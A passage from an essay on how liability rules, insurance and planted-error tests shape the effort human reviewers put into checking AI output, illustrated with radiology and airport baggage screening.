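Experience rating can have the same effect as a deductible, except that the policyholder pays later. If each claim added 20 to a doctor's future premiums, the doctor would make the same effort as with a deductible of 20. Parra and Winter show that this works only if the insurer is still learning how risky the policyholder is. An insurer that already knew would learn nothing new from a claim and would have no reason to raise the premium.

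A hospital's claims may reflect the vendor's software more than the work of the hospital's radiologists. An insurer could account for this by comparing hospitals that use the same software, but a small practice may have too few claims to compare. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

### Making the vendor pay only the shortfall

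Some users can't pay for all the harm they cause. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) proposes that the user should first pay as much as they can and the manufacturer should pay the rest, a rule it calls residual-manufacturer liability.

In the earlier example, the overseer owns 500 and checks a 99% accurate AI whose errors each do 10,000 of harm. Under this rule, the overseer pays 500 for an error and the vendor pays 9,500. For a given AI, the overseer's effort stays at 0.125, the same as under full user liability, because the vendor takes over only losses that the overseer could not have paid. But the vendor now expects to pay about 89 per prediction, so it has a strong reason to reduce errors.

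Hay and Spier prove that this is the best strict liability rule if users are alike, the market is competitive, and buyers can see how safe a product is. The price then includes the cost of any harm that users can't pay for, which discourages them from overusing the product.

The rule can fail badly when some users are much more dangerous than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of the people who want it, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, can't pay for any of it, and value the product at $310.01. If everyone bought it, the average harm would be $3 and the price would have to be $13. The safe users would then refuse to buy it, and the price would rise to $310 because only the dangerous users would remain. For every 100 potential buyers, the net benefit to society would fall from about $296 to one cent.

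Differences in wealth cause another problem. Users who can pay for the harm they cause don't want to pay a higher price to cover those who can't, so vendors offer these users a more expensive product, safer than it needs to be, that poorer users won't choose. Hay and Spier conclude that making only users liable is better if few of them are unable to pay.

A deployer could also exploit the rule by running its AI through a subsidiary with few assets. In the missed-tumour case, by contrast, the hospital and the insurers could probably pay the whole $1 million, so the vendor would owe nothing. Supporters of vendor liability would get little of what they want in such cases.

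### Insurers as safety inspectors

Insurers could do some of the checking that courts and vendors can't. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard because, once an insurer has collected the premium, it benefits from every loss it prevents. Insurers that find cheap ways to reduce risk can also charge less, which helps them compete.

Insurers give policyholders a reason to take care by offering discounts for precautions, inspecting them, teaching them how to avoid accidents and refusing some claims. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and car insurers often take 20% off the premium for cars with a device for tracing them after a theft. A hospital insurer could similarly charge less if a second radiologist re-read a sample of the scans that the AI had marked clear. Each hospital could then decide whether the discount was worth the cost of the extra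 readings.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about a breach, and employment insurers have coached companies mainly on how to avoid lawsuits. An insurer of AI users might likewise advise a hospital not to record when radiologists disagree with the AI.

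Trout thinks clearer and stricter liability would help, because legal manoeuvring would then save insurers less money. Insurers make more effort with large companies than with small ones. They also make more effort with potential catastrophes than with frequent small losses, where they can wait for claims data. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reports that insurers began offering AI liability policies with limits in the tens of millions in 2025–26, while other policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. More cover could weaken oversight if the insurers selling it don't look at how their customers check AI output.

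### Proving that people can still catch errors

Bauer's paper concerns professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups. A client can't tell from a well-written report whether anyone at the firm can still catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that has kept its staff in practice can signal this by promising to pay clients for errors. It will have to pay less often than a firm whose staff have lost the skill, so the promise costs it less.

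In Bauer's illustration, the AI fails on 25% of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that the firm misses. Skilled staff catch 83.8% of failures and unskilled staff 17.3%. If a firm with skilled staff and a firm with unskilled staff both promise $1 million for a proven error, the first expects to pay about $24,000 per job and the second about $124,000. The promise is informative because it costs the unskilled firm about $100,000 more per job.

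Now suppose both firms pass 90% of the risk to an insurer that charges them the same premium because it doesn't look at their staff. The gap falls to $10,000. Insurance could let the firms promise ten times as much, but this would only bring the gap back to $100,000. Extra cover doesn't make the firms easier to tell apart unless the insurer audits them.

Insurance also gives firms less reason to keep their staff in practice. Part of this effect comes from the insurer's fee, and the rest arises when the insurer charges the whole profession one rate, which makes skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones. An audit of training logs, staffing and practice drills can remove that subsidy.

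In the model, however, an insurer acting alone never pays for an audit. If all firms pay the same rate, an audit would end the extra profit the insurer makes from skilled firms. If premiums already reflect the skill of firms that make such promises, the insurer would pay for an audit and gain nothing. Skilled firms and clients benefit from audits, so Bauer suggests standards for documenting them, which would let firms buy an audit as part of an insurance policy. But clients who learn the audit's result may no longer need the promise.

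Bauer chose these numbers for illustration and had no data on how practice affects the share of errors people catch. Firms might also all decline to make such promises. As the AI improves, the difference between skilled and unskilled firms shrinks, until proving the difference costs more than it is worth.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports already measure something like the skill Bauer describes. Security officers examine X-ray images for bombs and guns that almost never appear, so the software occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon to a picture of a real bag. It immediately tells the officer whether they found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that, under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they find too few of these weapons.

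These tests provide the feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers stay alert. They could also teach people how often they miss things. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model of inattention, a larger share of liability leads users to put in more effort only if they know that their attention slips.

A hospital could plant errors to restore the incentive to check that an indemnity removes. If the indemnity leaves the doctor with 20% of the loss, effort falls to 0.05. Suppose the hospital also plants an error in 5% of cases, the doctor loses 80 for each one they miss, and a check finds a planted error with probability e. Each unit of effort then saves the doctor 0.05 × 80 = 4 in penalties and 1 in damages. That total of 5 is the same as under full liability, so effort returns to 0.25, while the vendor still pays 80% of real losses.

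The doctor would still miss three-quarters of the planted errors and lose an average of 3 per case. The hospital could spare the doctor this loss by paying a bonus of 80 for each planted error found, which would give the same incentive and cost the hospital an average of 1 per case. Either way, the extra checking saves 0.4 per prediction after the cost of effort, so the test is worthwhile only if running it costs less than 0.4 per prediction.

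The right penalty also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were 99% accurate, a penalty of 80 would produce an effort of 0.205, far more than the efficient 0.025. A penalty of 8 would be enough.

### Beating the test

The test works only if finding planted errors takes as much care as finding real ones. The table shows what happens if the doctor can recognise some of the planted errors at a glance.

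| Arrangement | Incentive per unit of effort | Effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 5 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| Indemnity leaving 20% | 1 | 0.05 | 9.75 |
| With planted errors, none obvious | 5 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| With planted errors, half obvious | 3 | 0.15 | 9.25 |
| With planted errors, all obvious | 1 | 0.05 | 9.75 |

In the last row the doctor gets a perfect score on the test while checking no more than before.

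Airport officers have noticed this problem. In the 2022 study, 51 of them rated 600 of the altered images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

These flaws seem to make the test only slightly easier. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers look for the weapons in these 600 images. Weapons at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but weapons that appeared to pass through another object were not. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the odd angles, officers at the airport would miss 12.8% of the weapons instead of 11.7%. They recommend adding weapons to moderately complicated bags, where flaws are rarer.

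To test radiologists, hospitals could use scans on which the AI really missed a tumour, which should look more natural than made-up errors. But hospitals can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already found, so a good score doesn't prove that a radiologist would notice a new kind.

Doctors could also protect themselves by rejecting every AI prediction. At an effort of 0.25, the doctor with the indemnity expects to lose about 5.4 per prediction in penalties, damages and effort. The doctor could avoid that loss by refusing to treat anyone the AI flagged, but patients with cancer would go untreated. To deter this if about 86% of predictions are correct, the hospital would have to charge the doctor more than about 6.3 for each correct one they rejected. But that charge might persuade a doctor who had checked and still had doubts to accept a wrong prediction.

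Individual doctors' scores are unreliable because each doctor sees few planted errors. A doctor who finds a quarter of them on average would usually find between two and nine out of 20. A hospital's combined score would be more reliable, and a vendor or insurer could base the price of cover on it rather than on checklists.

### Time, training and authority

Deployers can also make checking easier by giving reviewers more time and better training. If this halved the cost of effort in the running example, a doctor with 20% of the liability would raise their effort from 0.05 to 0.10. Doubling the doctor's share of the liability would have the same effect, but at the doctor's expense.

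Breaks may matter as much as the time allowed for each case. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre that studies security screening, cites a study in which airport officers' performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high. Even a well-designed penalty might do little to improve checking at a hospital that never rotates its radiologists.

Regulators may find some of the EU AI Act's duties on deployers hard to enforce. They can easily check whether a hospital has provided a training course, but not whether anyone learned from it. It is also hard to judge from documents how much authority staff have. Radiologists who are allowed to override the AI may hesitate to do so if they have to justify every delay to a manager.

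The time a radiologist spends on a scan is easier to measure than the care they take. A vendor that indemnified a hospital could require a minimum time per scan and a maximum number of scans per shift, and could check both in the software's logs. Those limits wouldn't guarantee careful reading, but they would stop the hospital from using the indemnity as a reason to rush radiologists.
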